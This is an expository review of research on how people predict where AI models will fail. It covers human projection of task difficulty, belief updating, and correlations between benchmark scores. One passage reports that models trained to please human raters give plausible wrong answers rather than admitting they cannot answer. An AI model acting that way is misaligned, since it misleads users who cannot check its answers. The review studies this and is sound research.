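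In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) explains why a better average score may not help users find the gaps in a model's knowledge. He compares that knowledge to a bridge whose spans alternate between a safe 2 metres and a dangerous 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80 percent of the way on the long spans. Doubling the number of supports shrinks the spans to 1 and 4 metres and makes the whole bridge safer, but the walker still spends 80 percent of the way on the longer ones. Single-variable calculus is a long span in the broad model's knowledge. Users could avoid the long spans if they knew where they were, but they can't work that out from the average.

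### Testing eight models

To find out whether real models cause this problem, Vafa and colleagues needed a score that compares people's beliefs with a model's answers. Let y be 1 if the model answers x correctly and 0 if it does not, let b be the person's belief after seeing the answer to x′, and let a be the cost of a mistake. The weighted accuracy for one pair of questions is

yb + a(1 − y)(1 − b)

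When the model is right, the score is the person's belief that it would be right, and when it is wrong, the score is their doubt multiplied by *a*. The researchers averaged the scores over many pairs and rescaled the result so that someone who always knew whether the model would be right would score 1.

Each value of a corresponds to a threshold for relying on the model. A user with belief b expects to gain b from correct answers and lose a(1 − b) to mistakes, so relying on the model is worthwhile when b is at least a/(1 + a). The threshold is 50 percent if the loss from a mistake equals the gain from a correct answer, 90 percent if the loss is 9 times the gain, and 99 percent if it is 99 times the gain.

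The researchers scored eight models, five of which appear here.

| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.390 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored highest at the 50 percent threshold and lowest at 99 percent. Alpaca, one of the smallest, did the reverse. Vafa and colleagues concluded that people can place false confidence in larger models and so use them where they fail. This is plausibly because a capable model gets more of the observed questions right, which raises people's expectations even for the questions it will get wrong.

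A capable model can score higher without anyone learning anything about it, so GPT-4's lead at 50 percent does not show that people predict its successes especially well. Someone who gave every model a 60 percent chance of being right on every question, whatever they had seen, would score 0.56 for a model that is right 80 percent of the time and 0.48 for one that is right 40 percent of the time.

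The result at 99 percent is harder to explain this way, because the same unobservant person would give the more capable model a slightly higher score there too (0.41 against 0.40). But the effect is very small. At that threshold the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, so GPT-4's score of 0.379 means that the average belief that it would answer those questions correctly was a little over 60 percent. For Alpaca the average was only a percentage point or two lower. The researchers used 500 pairs of questions and gave no margins of error, and GPT-4 was still the best of the eight models at the 90 percent threshold. GPT-4 also came last at 99 percent under a different scoring rule, but that check relied on the same kind of simulated beliefs.

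The researchers calculated these beliefs rather than collecting them from respondents. They had trained BERT to predict whether a belief would change, but not by how much. Where it predicted no change, they kept the prior belief. Otherwise, they adjusted it using the average beliefs that respondents had reported after correct and incorrect answers. The score also uses these beliefs directly, without applying the threshold. A user who insisted on 99 percent confidence would probably have refused many of the questions on which the average belief was about 60 percent. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 would have done worse than Alpaca with cautious users, and its models are now long out of date.

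### Failures with real respondents

A smaller experiment by Vafa and colleagues, which used real beliefs, gives better evidence that people misjudge language models. Respondents saw answers to high school chemistry questions and logic puzzles without knowing which came from language models and which from people. They then estimated whether the same person or model would answer another question correctly. Across 585 pairs, respondents' confidence predicted people's performance better than models' performance. People were right more often than models when respondents expected a correct answer, and wrong more often when respondents expected a wrong one.

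The respondents did not know whether a person or a model had answered, so the difference must come from which questions each gets right rather than from attitudes to AI. This agrees with the moon-landing experiment, in which students predicted a human pilot more accurately than an AI pilot even when they had no information about either. But the answers came from only 15 people and covered two kinds of question.

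The main survey also includes cases where a correct answer to one question did not predict success on another. Respondents who saw a correct answer to an economics calculation raised their estimate of success on a basic arithmetic problem, which Llama-2 70B got wrong. Others saw a correct answer about which position a footballer was playing after a series of swaps and expected success on a nearly identical puzzle, but the model failed it. The model also identified Hume's view of morality but failed to pick out which of two short scenarios described something clearly wrong.

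Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, offer an explanation for such failures. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in the definition and in every example. A few well-chosen questions can therefore establish that a person understands haikus. The same questions work for a language model only if it misunderstands concepts the way people do.

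Researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still misclassified about 27 percent of examples, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and failed about 40 percent of the time when asked to produce or edit an example. Someone who saw only the definitions would have expected much better results, though the researchers did not measure people's expectations, and newer models may fail less often.

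Inferring broad competence from success on a narrow task often works when judging people, because their skills in different areas draw on shared mental capacities. It is a mistake when a system's abilities are not related in the same way. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) calls this inference a fallacy of composition, which is too harsh as a general description.

### What people learn from repeated observations

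Respondents in the main survey saw only one answer before revising each estimate, but real users see many. Vafa and colleagues suggested that the beliefs people form after several answers might be calculated from the single-answer data with Bayes' rule, but they did not test this. According to MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people*, they also wanted to study how beliefs change as people keep using a model.

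In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) followed 240 people through ten rounds of each of three tasks. A simulated assistant was right 30 percent of the time when spotting grammatical errors, 60 percent when planning a day trip and 90 percent when answering questions about pictures. In each round, participants chose whether to use the assistant's answer, learned whether that answer was correct and estimated the assistant's chance of being right next time.

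Participants moved their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. The researchers calculated the required amount mostly from how much participants had said a single success or failure would change their beliefs. Participants also carried their impressions over to the next task, and those who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next with one 3 to 4 points higher. General optimism about AI could explain part of this link. But the assistant's actual accuracy on one task also predicted expectations for the next when the analysis left out participants' final estimates from the first task, so experience probably played a part.

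Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between unrelated tasks as irrational. This seems too strict, because someone who believes that a good assistant tends to be good at many things should generalize to some extent. How far they should generalize depends on how strongly AI abilities are correlated. The carry-over also qualifies the finding of sparse updating, because ten observations of one system can change expectations of unrelated tasks, even if one answer usually does not.

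Even so, individual answers often had no visible effect. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the same 7,200 rounds in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that 67.3 percent of estimates did not change, although each answer came from the task that participants were predicting. When estimates did change, they changed almost as much as Bayes' rule required. Errors were slightly more likely than correct answers to change an estimate, even after the researchers allowed for how surprising each result was. So people's expectation of success may not fully explain why errors have more effect.

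People may leave an estimate unchanged even when their belief has shifted slightly. In the earlier example, a correct answer should have raised a 60 percent estimate by only 4 points, and many people would not bother to move a slider for so small a change. This may partly explain why participants in the survey by Vafa and colleagues changed their estimates so rarely. But those who never moved the slider in 30 rounds were probably not right from the start, since they ended each task with estimates about 30 points away from the assistant's real accuracy, compared with 21 points for everyone else.

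Money does not seem to make people respond much more strongly to an AI's failures. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which paid 50 cents if it succeeded. Someone who cared only about average winnings would bid 45 cents if they expected the tool to succeed 90 percent of the time and 25 cents if they expected 50 percent. Bids averaged 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Participants had to write the tool's instructions, so they may have doubted their own skill as well as the tool's.

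The researchers had also expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complex ones. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

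## Human difficulty as a guide to AI difficulty

Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on simple diagrams to do more damage because earlier experiments suggested they would. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) proposed that people judge an AI system by the same task features they use to judge a person. They call this human projection. Difficulty is the most obvious of these features. Someone who finds algebra harder than counting will probably expect an AI system to find it harder too.

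This expectation fails when a system's performance is jagged, meaning it succeeds at tasks people find hard and fails at tasks people find easy. ChatGPT, for example, passed a business school course but miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". Jagged performance doesn't always mislead people. Anthis and colleagues point out that a calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and incapable of language, yet people rely on it without hesitation because they know what it can do. Language models are more confusing because they attempt almost any task, and users have to guess which ones they will fail.

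### The theory of human projection

Dreyfuss and Raux start from two assumptions. The first is that people reason roughly as the item response model does, with a single scale for ability and difficulty. The second is that people who judge how hard a task is for an AI system mix in how hard it is for humans:

perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × true AI difficulty

The weight λ (lambda) is 0 for an overseer who ignores human difficulty and 1 for an overseer who relies on nothing else. If a task has a difficulty of 80 for people and 20 for the AI system, an overseer with a λ of 0.5 will estimate its difficulty for the AI system at 50.

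Dreyfuss and Raux also suggest that λ arises because people take human difficulty as a first guess and correct it with whatever they know about the system. The vaguer their knowledge, the less they correct the guess and the closer λ is to 1. Projection may therefore be reasonable for a newcomer, and Dreyfuss and Raux take no position on whether it is a bias.

The theory predicts that before people see an AI system do anything, they will expect it to do worse on tasks that are harder for humans. It also predicts that after seeing the system attempt a task, they will lower their expectations more if it fails at an easy task than if it fails at a hard one, and raise them more if it succeeds at a hard task than if it succeeds at an easy one. The item response model produces the same pattern, because surprising results change its estimates most.

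### The mathematics experiment

To test these predictions, Dreyfuss and Raux gave adults recruited online 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international mathematics test for pupils from fourth grade to high school. They defined each problem's difficulty as the percentage of these adults who got it wrong. In August 2023 they gave the same problems to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. ChatGPT got 82 percent right, compared with 67 percent for the adults. But it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, and its results did not correlate significantly with how difficult the problems were for people.

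The researchers then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's performance and 222 others to predict a randomly chosen person's. Each participant tried to solve ten problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT or the other person had solved them. They received a small bonus for accurate estimates. Neither group knew about the other, so nothing prompted them to compare ChatGPT with people. The table gives approximate success rates.

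| | Easiest problems | Hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| People, actual | 95% | 21% |
| People, predicted | 85% | 30% |
| ChatGPT, actual | 80% | 80% |
| ChatGPT, predicted | 90% | 65% |

Participants' average estimate of ChatGPT's overall score, 80 percent, was nearly right, but they misjudged which problems it would fail. For each extra point of human difficulty, the success rate they predicted fell by 0.32 percentage points for ChatGPT and by 0.65 for a person.

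The gentler slope for ChatGPT might mean that people projected human difficulty onto it only partly, or that they thought it was better at mathematics, since a very able agent's performance drops less as problems get harder. To separate these explanations, Dreyfuss and Raux looked at the 10% of participants most optimistic about other people's performance in mathematics. Their predictions for people had a slope of −0.35, close to the −0.32 for ChatGPT. This suggests that people projected human difficulty almost fully onto a machine they considered talented, though the optimistic group had only about 22 members.

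In the second part of the experiment, participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving a hard problem, saw it succeed or fail at another problem, and revised their estimate. The results for 809 people agreed with the theory. Seeing ChatGPT solve a hard problem raised estimates by roughly 13 percentage points more than seeing it solve an easy one, and seeing it fail at an easy problem lowered them by roughly 5 points more than seeing it fail at a hard one.

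Similarity between tasks may explain why difficulty mattered less after failures. Participants had to predict performance on a hard problem. Failure on another hard problem is weaker evidence of low general ability than failure on an easy one, but it comes from a more similar task, so difficulty and similarity push predictions in opposite directions. Success on a hard problem is stronger evidence of ability and also comes from a more similar task, so both factors favour predicting success. People in the robot experiments also generalised most between similar tasks.

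Human difficulty may have been a slightly better guide than the experiment suggests. ChatGPT's accuracy did fall by about 0.1 percentage points per point of difficulty, and with a standard error of about 0.1, the true decline could be steeper. Dreyfuss and Raux also tested GPT-4 and Google's chatbot Bard. GPT-4's accuracy fell about as gradually as ChatGPT's, but Bard's fell by 0.3 percentage points per point of difficulty, almost exactly the decline participants had expected for ChatGPT. Someone who used human difficulty to predict Bard's accuracy would have overestimated it but would have been right about which problems Bard was most likely to get wrong.

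### Why projection leads to all-or-nothing adoption

A manager who can give work to either employees or an AI system often does best by dividing it between them. Suppose people succeed at 78 percent of the easy tasks and 23 percent of the hard ones, while the AI system succeeds at 66 percent of both. The manager should give the easy tasks to people and the hard ones to the AI system. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that a manager who fully projects human difficulty onto the AI system will never settle on dividing the work.

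If the manager starts with this division, the AI system does far better on the hard tasks than people would, so the manager concludes that it has high ability. According to the item response model, an agent that can do 66 percent of these hard tasks should do about 96 percent of the easy ones. That is well above the 78 percent that people achieve, so the manager hands over the easy tasks too.

The AI system then succeeds at only 66 percent of the easy tasks, which should make the manager return to the original division. But the manager assumes that no agent can be better than people at hard tasks and worse at easy ones, and so looks for the single level of ability that best fits both results. That level predicts success on 90 percent of the easy tasks and 42 percent of the hard ones. Both figures are higher than those for people, so the manager keeps giving the AI system all the work. If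 its results had been poor enough, the same reasoning would have led the manager to stop using it altogether. A manager who kept an ability profile, with a separate estimate for each kind of task, would avoid both mistakes.

Economists call a stable outcome of this kind a Berk-Nash equilibrium. The manager makes the best choice given their beliefs, and those beliefs explain the results they see as well as their theory allows. Not using the AI system at all is always an equilibrium too, because a manager who never tries it sees no evidence that it works.

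Dreyfuss and Raux extend the argument to AI systems that improve over time. A manager who projects human difficulty onto such a system adopts it too late, because its overall record still looks worse than people's when it first overtakes them at hard tasks. Once its overall record looks better, the manager overuses it, assigning it even the easy tasks that people still do better.

### Sixty rounds with a human-like AI or a black box

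In August 2024 Dreyfuss and Raux tested this argument on 117 people, using the success rates from the example above. Participants gave each of 60 mathematics problems, half easy for people and half hard, either to the AI system or to a randomly chosen person. After each choice they found out whether the problem was solved correctly, and they earned 3 cents for every success. At the end they decided who should solve ten more problems of each type, with up to $2 at stake.

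For about half of the participants, the researchers called the AI system Morgan, gave it a human-like logo, and displayed its sample answers as if someone were typing them. For the others, they called it a "black box" and avoided any suggestion of a person, assuming that people would project less onto a system that seemed less human.

| Final choice | Morgan | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| AI for all problems | 34% | 15% |
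| AI for hard problems only (the best choice) | 55% | 73% |

The black box description more than halved over-adoption. In an earlier sample of 309 people, over-adoption was also lower with the black box, but the best choice was no more common. Dreyfuss and Raux think this was because many participants misjudged which set of problems was harder for people. So they labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school" for the second sample, which produced the figures in the table.

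These results don't fit the strict version of the theory. Under full projection, no one would divide the work, yet 55 percent of the Morgan group did. By the end of the 60 rounds, this group had learned that human difficulty made no difference to Morgan, and rated Morgan's chance of success at 71 percent on the easy problems and 70 percent on the hard ones.

Some of the over-adoption probably came from optimism. The Morgan group initially expected the AI system to solve 89 percent of the easy problems, compared with 75 percent in the black box group. After 60 rounds, the Morgan group still overrated the system slightly and saw little difference between it and people, whose success on the easy problems they put at 72 percent. But the difference in over-adoption between the groups remained when the researchers adjusted for initial expectations. The earlier sample also provides some direct evidence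 of projection. Participants who rated Morgan more highly on the easy problems also tended to rate it more highly on the hard ones, while the black box group's final ratings showed no clear link between the two.

In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, presenting language models as companions hardly changed how much people relied on a chatbot. The results may differ because Chen's participants decided whether to accept individual answers, whereas these participants decided which kinds of work to hand over. A human-like presentation may matter more when people have to generalise.

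### Mistakes that a person would not make

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment on a different kind of projection, using a chatbot called Dewey on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to the most similar one in a collection of prepared questions and displays an answer that the website's staff have checked. When it fails, it usually gives a good answer to a different question. For example, a parent who asks which car seat to buy may get advice on where in the car to install it, or a comparison of baby food brands. Both answers are useless to the parent, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

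The researchers asked parents to rate how useful Dewey's failed answers were and to estimate how likely a reasonable person would be to misunderstand the question in the same way. They chose five pairs of answers that were equally useless but differed in how reasonable the misunderstanding was. In the main experiment, 905 people who had or wanted children read three useful answers followed by two failures, which were reasonable for one group and unreasonable for the other.

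Participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80 percent more after the unreasonable failures than after the reasonable ones, and their trust fell 75 percent more. When offered a link to either Dewey or a collection of parenting articles at the end, 39 percent chose Dewey after the unreasonable failures, compared with 49 percent after the reasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 1.3 percent of those who had seen unreasonable failures used Dewey (about 6 people), compared with 3.3 percent of those who had seen reasonable ones (about 15 people).

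So strange errors can drive people away from a real product, though it is less clear whether those people were wrong to leave. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that they overreacted, because most of Dewey's answers are useful. But Dewey's good overall record doesn't show whether chatbots that make odd mistakes tend to make more mistakes. Odd mistakes are also easier for users to catch. A parent who asks about car seats and reads about baby food will notice the error at once, but might miss a more reasonable one.

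### Why easy failures did not lower bids

Anthis and colleagues found no significant difference in bids between failures on simple diagrams and failures on complex ones. Their experiment differed from those of Dreyfuss and Raux in several ways.

| | Mathematics | Parenting chatbot | Diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 809 | 905 | 577 |
| What they saw | One success or failure | Three successes, then two failures | Ten attempts, with one, three or five failures |
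| What the researchers varied | Difficulty of the problem | Reasonableness of the failures | Difficulty of the failed diagrams |
| Main measure | Estimated chance of success | Choice between two free links | Bid to use the tool |
| Incentive | Up to 30 cents for an accurate estimate | None for the choice of link | 50 cents if the tool succeeds |

The results conflict less than they seem to, because participants in the diagram experiment all saw the tool attempt the same ten diagrams, with both successes and failures. If it failed at the simple ones, it succeeded at the complex ones, so the hard successes could offset the easy failures. In the simplest item response model they offset each other exactly, because estimated ability depends only on how many of the ten tasks the agent completes. Even someone who fully projected human difficulty onto the tool could therefore have bid the same amount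 whether it failed at the simple diagrams or the complex ones. In the mathematics experiment, participants saw only one result, so there was no other result to offset it.

The bids also covered eight new diagrams of varying complexity. Participants who had noticed that the tool failed at simple diagrams might have bid less for those and more for complex ones, leaving their average bid unchanged.

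Anthis and colleagues offer a related explanation, which separates how well a tool's failures match users' expectations from how easily users can see the pattern in them. Failures on the simplest diagrams are unexpected but easy to notice, especially because the researchers showed the diagrams in rough order of difficulty. Users who know where a tool fails can avoid using it there. The researchers suggest repeating the experiment with patterns that are harder to spot, such as failures caused by unusual characters in a diagram's labels.

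The failures on simple diagrams may also have been less surprising than those in the mathematics experiment, because the diagrams varied less in how hard they were for people. The simplest had three boxes and the most complex had seven, which take longer to draw, but most people can manage both. In the mathematics experiment, fewer than one in ten adults failed the easy problems, and more than three quarters failed the hard ones.

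Bids also reflect people's attitude to risk and doubts about their own skill, as well as their beliefs about the tool. When Anthis and colleagues asked more general questions, such as whether AI makes people more productive, failures on simple diagrams did lower the answers slightly more than failures on complex ones. The difference was only just significant in a one-sided test.

Familiarity with AI may also matter. Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five failures on simple diagrams bid less than those who saw five failures on complex ones. People who read or watched things about AI more often showed no such difference. Anthis and colleagues did not plan this comparison in advance, so it needs to be replicated, but the result is consistent with the idea that λ falls as people learn about AI. If that idea is right, projection may have weakened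 since Dreyfuss and Raux ran their mathematics experiment in late 2023, because more people have heard that AI can fail at simple things.

### Does human difficulty predict AI errors?

Human difficulty was a poor guide to ChatGPT's performance in mathematics, but it can be a better guide in other cases. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) compared human difficulty with the errors of 32 language models released between 2020 and 2023. Ten were OpenAI's GPT models, ten were Meta's LLaMA models, and twelve were BLOOM models from the BigScience research project.

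The researchers gave the models five kinds of task: adding numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambling anagrams, naming the largest city within a given distance of another, answering science questions, and transforming information, such as putting a patient's medicines in alphabetical order. They worded each task in 15 ways and scored about 4.2 million answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant. An answer was avoidant if the model refused, said it did not know, or produced text that did not answer the question.

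To measure difficulty, Zhou and colleagues asked people how likely the average person was to fail sample questions. They then looked for simple features that matched these judgements, such as the number of letters in an anagram or the number of times a sum requires carrying a digit. This let them place every question on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 means people expect everyone to fail.

Accuracy fell as human difficulty rose, and the correlations were high for every family and task except BLOOM on addition. But the models also failed at very easy questions. No LLaMA model got 60 percent of the easiest questions right. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor GPT-3.5 mainly at medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy questions. There was no level of difficulty at which a user could count on a correct answer, except in science, where GPT-4's answers were almost perfect up to medium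 difficulty. A model that could add 50-digit numbers might still fail when given the prompt "Add 3913 and 92", then get the sum right when the user typed "3913 + 92 =".

The strong correlations in this research are compatible with the lack of one in the mathematics experiment. Zhou and colleagues sorted the questions for each task into 30 bands of difficulty and averaged the results over many questions and wordings, which removes most of the luck in individual answers. Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT each problem only once. Their problems also stopped at high school level, while Zhou and colleagues included sums and science questions that almost nobody can do, and a relationship is easier to detect over a wider range of difficulty. Human difficulty can therefore predict fairly well how a model's average score will change as tasks get harder, even if it is little help in predicting whether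 the model will get a particular question right.

Human difficulty can help an evaluator plan tests, but it doesn't justify skipping any. If a model fails half of its moderately difficult programming exercises, it will probably do worse on very difficult ones. But the evaluator can't assume that the model has mastered the easy exercises, or that it can't solve a hard exercise if it fails an easy one.

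### Wrong answers that people accept

Errors on easy questions would matter less if users caught them. In a second human study, Zhou and colleagues asked people, mostly non-experts, to judge whether the models' answers were correct, incorrect or avoidant, or to say that they were unsure. Participants frequently accepted wrong answers as correct. This risk was low only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams. Anagrams are simple to check because anyone can compare their letters with those of the proposed word. For the questions about cities and science and for the transformation tasks, the researchers found no level of difficulty at which errors were rare and people reliably noticed them.

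Participants recognised which questions were hard but did not reject answers to them more often, even though the models made more errors on them. In the mathematics experiment, however, people expected ChatGPT to do worse on harder problems, possibly because they made their predictions without seeing its answers. When people see a plausible answer, they may judge it by how it reads and forget how difficult the question was. Similarly, Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised people's trust without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

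Training also removed a warning sign. When the earliest models could not answer a question, they often produced text that was obviously not an answer. Later models, trained to follow instructions and please human raters, tended to give a plausible wrong answer instead, and GPT-4 hardly ever avoided a question. Models that still avoided some questions did not avoid hard ones much more often than easy ones. Zhou and colleagues recommend training models to decline questions they are likely to get wrong. They also suggest collecting more data on what people find difficult and training models to make their errors where people expect them. Users would then predict a model's abilities more accurately without having to change how they think.

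### Newer models

Zhou and colleagues reported error rates for models that are now out of date. Several experts said the models were already out of date when the article appeared, in comments collected in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024). The article had left out o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Pablo Haya, a computational linguist in Madrid, tried the article's example prompts on a preview version of o1 and saw a significant improvement on problems that GPT-4 had failed. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, a researcher at the Open University of Catalonia, objected that tasks such as anagrams and addition are particularly hard for language models and that few people use the models for them.

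A few successful prompts cannot show that a newer model is reliable on all easy questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and Anthis and colleagues still describe leading systems as jagged, although their examples, such as miscounted letters, come from research published in 2023 and 2024. Some old gaps closed quickly. GPT-4 solved about 95 percent of the school mathematics problems on which Dreyfuss and Raux tested it, including nearly all of the easiest. An overseer who remembers ChatGPT as failing a fifth of such problems, regardless of difficulty, will underrate its successors.

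## Whether AI abilities go together: benchmark correlations and ability profiles

How hard people find a task is an unreliable guide to whether an AI system will fail it, but an overseer can also use the system's record on other tasks. If models that do well on one test usually do well on others, a good programming score is some evidence of ability in law or biology. Children who do well in one school subject usually do well in others. Researchers can check whether the same is true of AI systems by comparing many models' scores on different tests.

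### Correlations between benchmarks

The research organisation Epoch AI compared at least 15 benchmarks, chosen so that every pair shared at least five models. For each pair it calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if both benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order reverses the other. The median correlation was 0.73. Epoch also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and everything else. The median was 0.79 for pairs within a category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

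If these figures are ordinary correlations and scores follow a bell curve, an overseer can use them to predict a model's score on one test from its score on another. Suppose a model scores one standard deviation above average on the first test. About one model in six would score at least that high. If the correlation is r, the model's expected score on the second test is r standard deviations above average. Its actual score varies around that prediction with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), compared with 1 for an overseer who hasn't seen the first result.

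| Pair of tests | Correlation | Expected score on the second test | Leftover spread | Chance of a below-average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same category | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 10% |
| Any pair | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 14% |
| Different categories | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 18% |

With a correlation of 0.73, knowing an AI system's result on one test removes about a third of the uncertainty about its result on the other. A coding test is nearly as informative about a mathematics test as another mathematics test would be. Biswas and colleagues treated any carry-over of expectations between unrelated tasks as irrational, but with correlations like these, someone who knows nothing else about an assistant should base much of what they expect on one task on its performance on another.

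### One number for each model

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, went further and placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Epoch uses their method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model one number. The method assumes that

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

This is the item response formula with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. Each benchmark has its own slope, which accounts for how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. The researchers had scores for 1,324 model-benchmark pairs, about a fifth of those possible, and the formula supplies estimates for the rest.

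On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for an average of 81 percent of the variation between models. That figure is inflated because the formula was fitted to the same scores. For a harder test, Ho and colleagues compared the models' capability numbers with their time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long people need for the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. The capability numbers accounted for 85 percent of the variation in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), while the typical single benchmark accounted for 62 percent. An overseer who wants to predict performance on a new kind of task should therefore combine many old results rather than rely on one.

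A single number still misses some differences. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several of them did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

A follow-up analysis, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, looked for such patterns with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then the weighted sum that accounts for most of what is left. The first component accounted for about half the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight, so it resembles a general ability. The second was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating a computer or playing a factory-building game, and low if they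 were good at interpreting video or solving the hardest mathematics problems. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch named the second component "Claudiness". These models all date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may not follow the pattern.

Epoch offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want them all and developers work on them all at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced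 mathematics as a by-product.

For an overseer, the two worlds differ most on untested abilities. In a deep world, a high index is good evidence of an untested ability, but in a contingent world it is good evidence only for the kinds of task that developers usually work on. In such a world, a model might lack an unusual skill because no developer cared about it, or have one that its index would not predict because its developer trained for it specially.

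### The effect of age and size

Including models released years apart inflates the correlations between benchmarks, because newer models tend to score higher on almost all of them. Suppose that old models average 0 points on each of two tests and new models average 4. Within each generation, scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, and scores on the two tests are uncorrelated. If half the models are old and half are new, the correlation across all of them is 0.8, but an overseer comparing two new models could not use their scores on one test to predict which would do better on the other. Epoch gives this warning about its own figures. Its time-horizon data run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any benchmark would rank those two the same way.

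Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, estimated the size of the effect. He used the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90 percent of the variation. Krakauer then fitted a straight-line trend over time to each benchmark and kept only how far each model scored above or below the trend for its release date. The first component still accounted for 77 percent, and the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.71. So progress over time does not fully explain the general factor in these data, although some of its effect may remain because scores did not improve in a perfectly straight line.

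Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such analyses is largely a proxy for the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. In his statistical model, size influences several abilities, which in turn determine the scores. It predicted results on benchmarks he had held back more accurately than an existing method that does not separate size from ability.

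Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that Kearns also used. About 40 percent of the variation in scores was linked to model size. They also compared several theories of how the underlying abilities are organised, testing how well each could distinguish right answers from wrong ones in data not used to fit it. A single general ability reached a discrimination of 0.90. Adding a specific ability for each of the six benchmarks raised this to 0.95, but six unrelated abilities also reached 0.95. A general ability alone therefore predicts individual answers well, but it misses something particular to each benchmark. The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, because many of the models are modified copies of a few base models.

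Whether an overseer should correct for models' age and size depends on which models they are comparing. Abilities tend to improve together, which helps in predicting what next year's models will do but not in choosing between two large models released in the same month. In the second case, the overseer should expect a weaker link between one ability and another.

### Is the general factor weakening?

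Krakauer also divided the models by release date. Among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the first component accounted for 92 percent of the variation on the five benchmarks. Among seven released between April and September 2024, it accounted for 77 percent. He attributes the fall to specialisation. He says developers at first mostly trained larger versions of the same design, and later began to try different architectures and to train specially for code. For models released after September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, the first component accounted for 64 percent of the variation on four benchmarks. But only four models had all the scores, too few to confirm that a second factor had emerged.

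Fourteen models are weak evidence for a decline in correlations, and rising scores could also have caused it. The average score rose from 59 to 80 percent between the first two periods. When most models score near the top of a test, their scores differ less, and luck accounts for more of the remaining differences. Correlations then fall even if the underlying abilities are as closely linked as before.

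Krakauer's data do not support his further claim that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. He based it on the scores left after subtracting the general factor, where seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative and the average was −0.24. But the five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the general factor, so subtracting it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average. Each model's leftover scores must then add up to about zero, so a high score on one benchmark forces lower ones elsewhere. With five benchmarks, this produces an average correlation of about −0.25 whether or not there is any trade-off. Some pairs depart far enough from that figure to suggest real groupings. Competition mathematics and graduate science were still positively correlated (0.59), while school arithmetic and graduate science had a strong negative correlation (−0.80).

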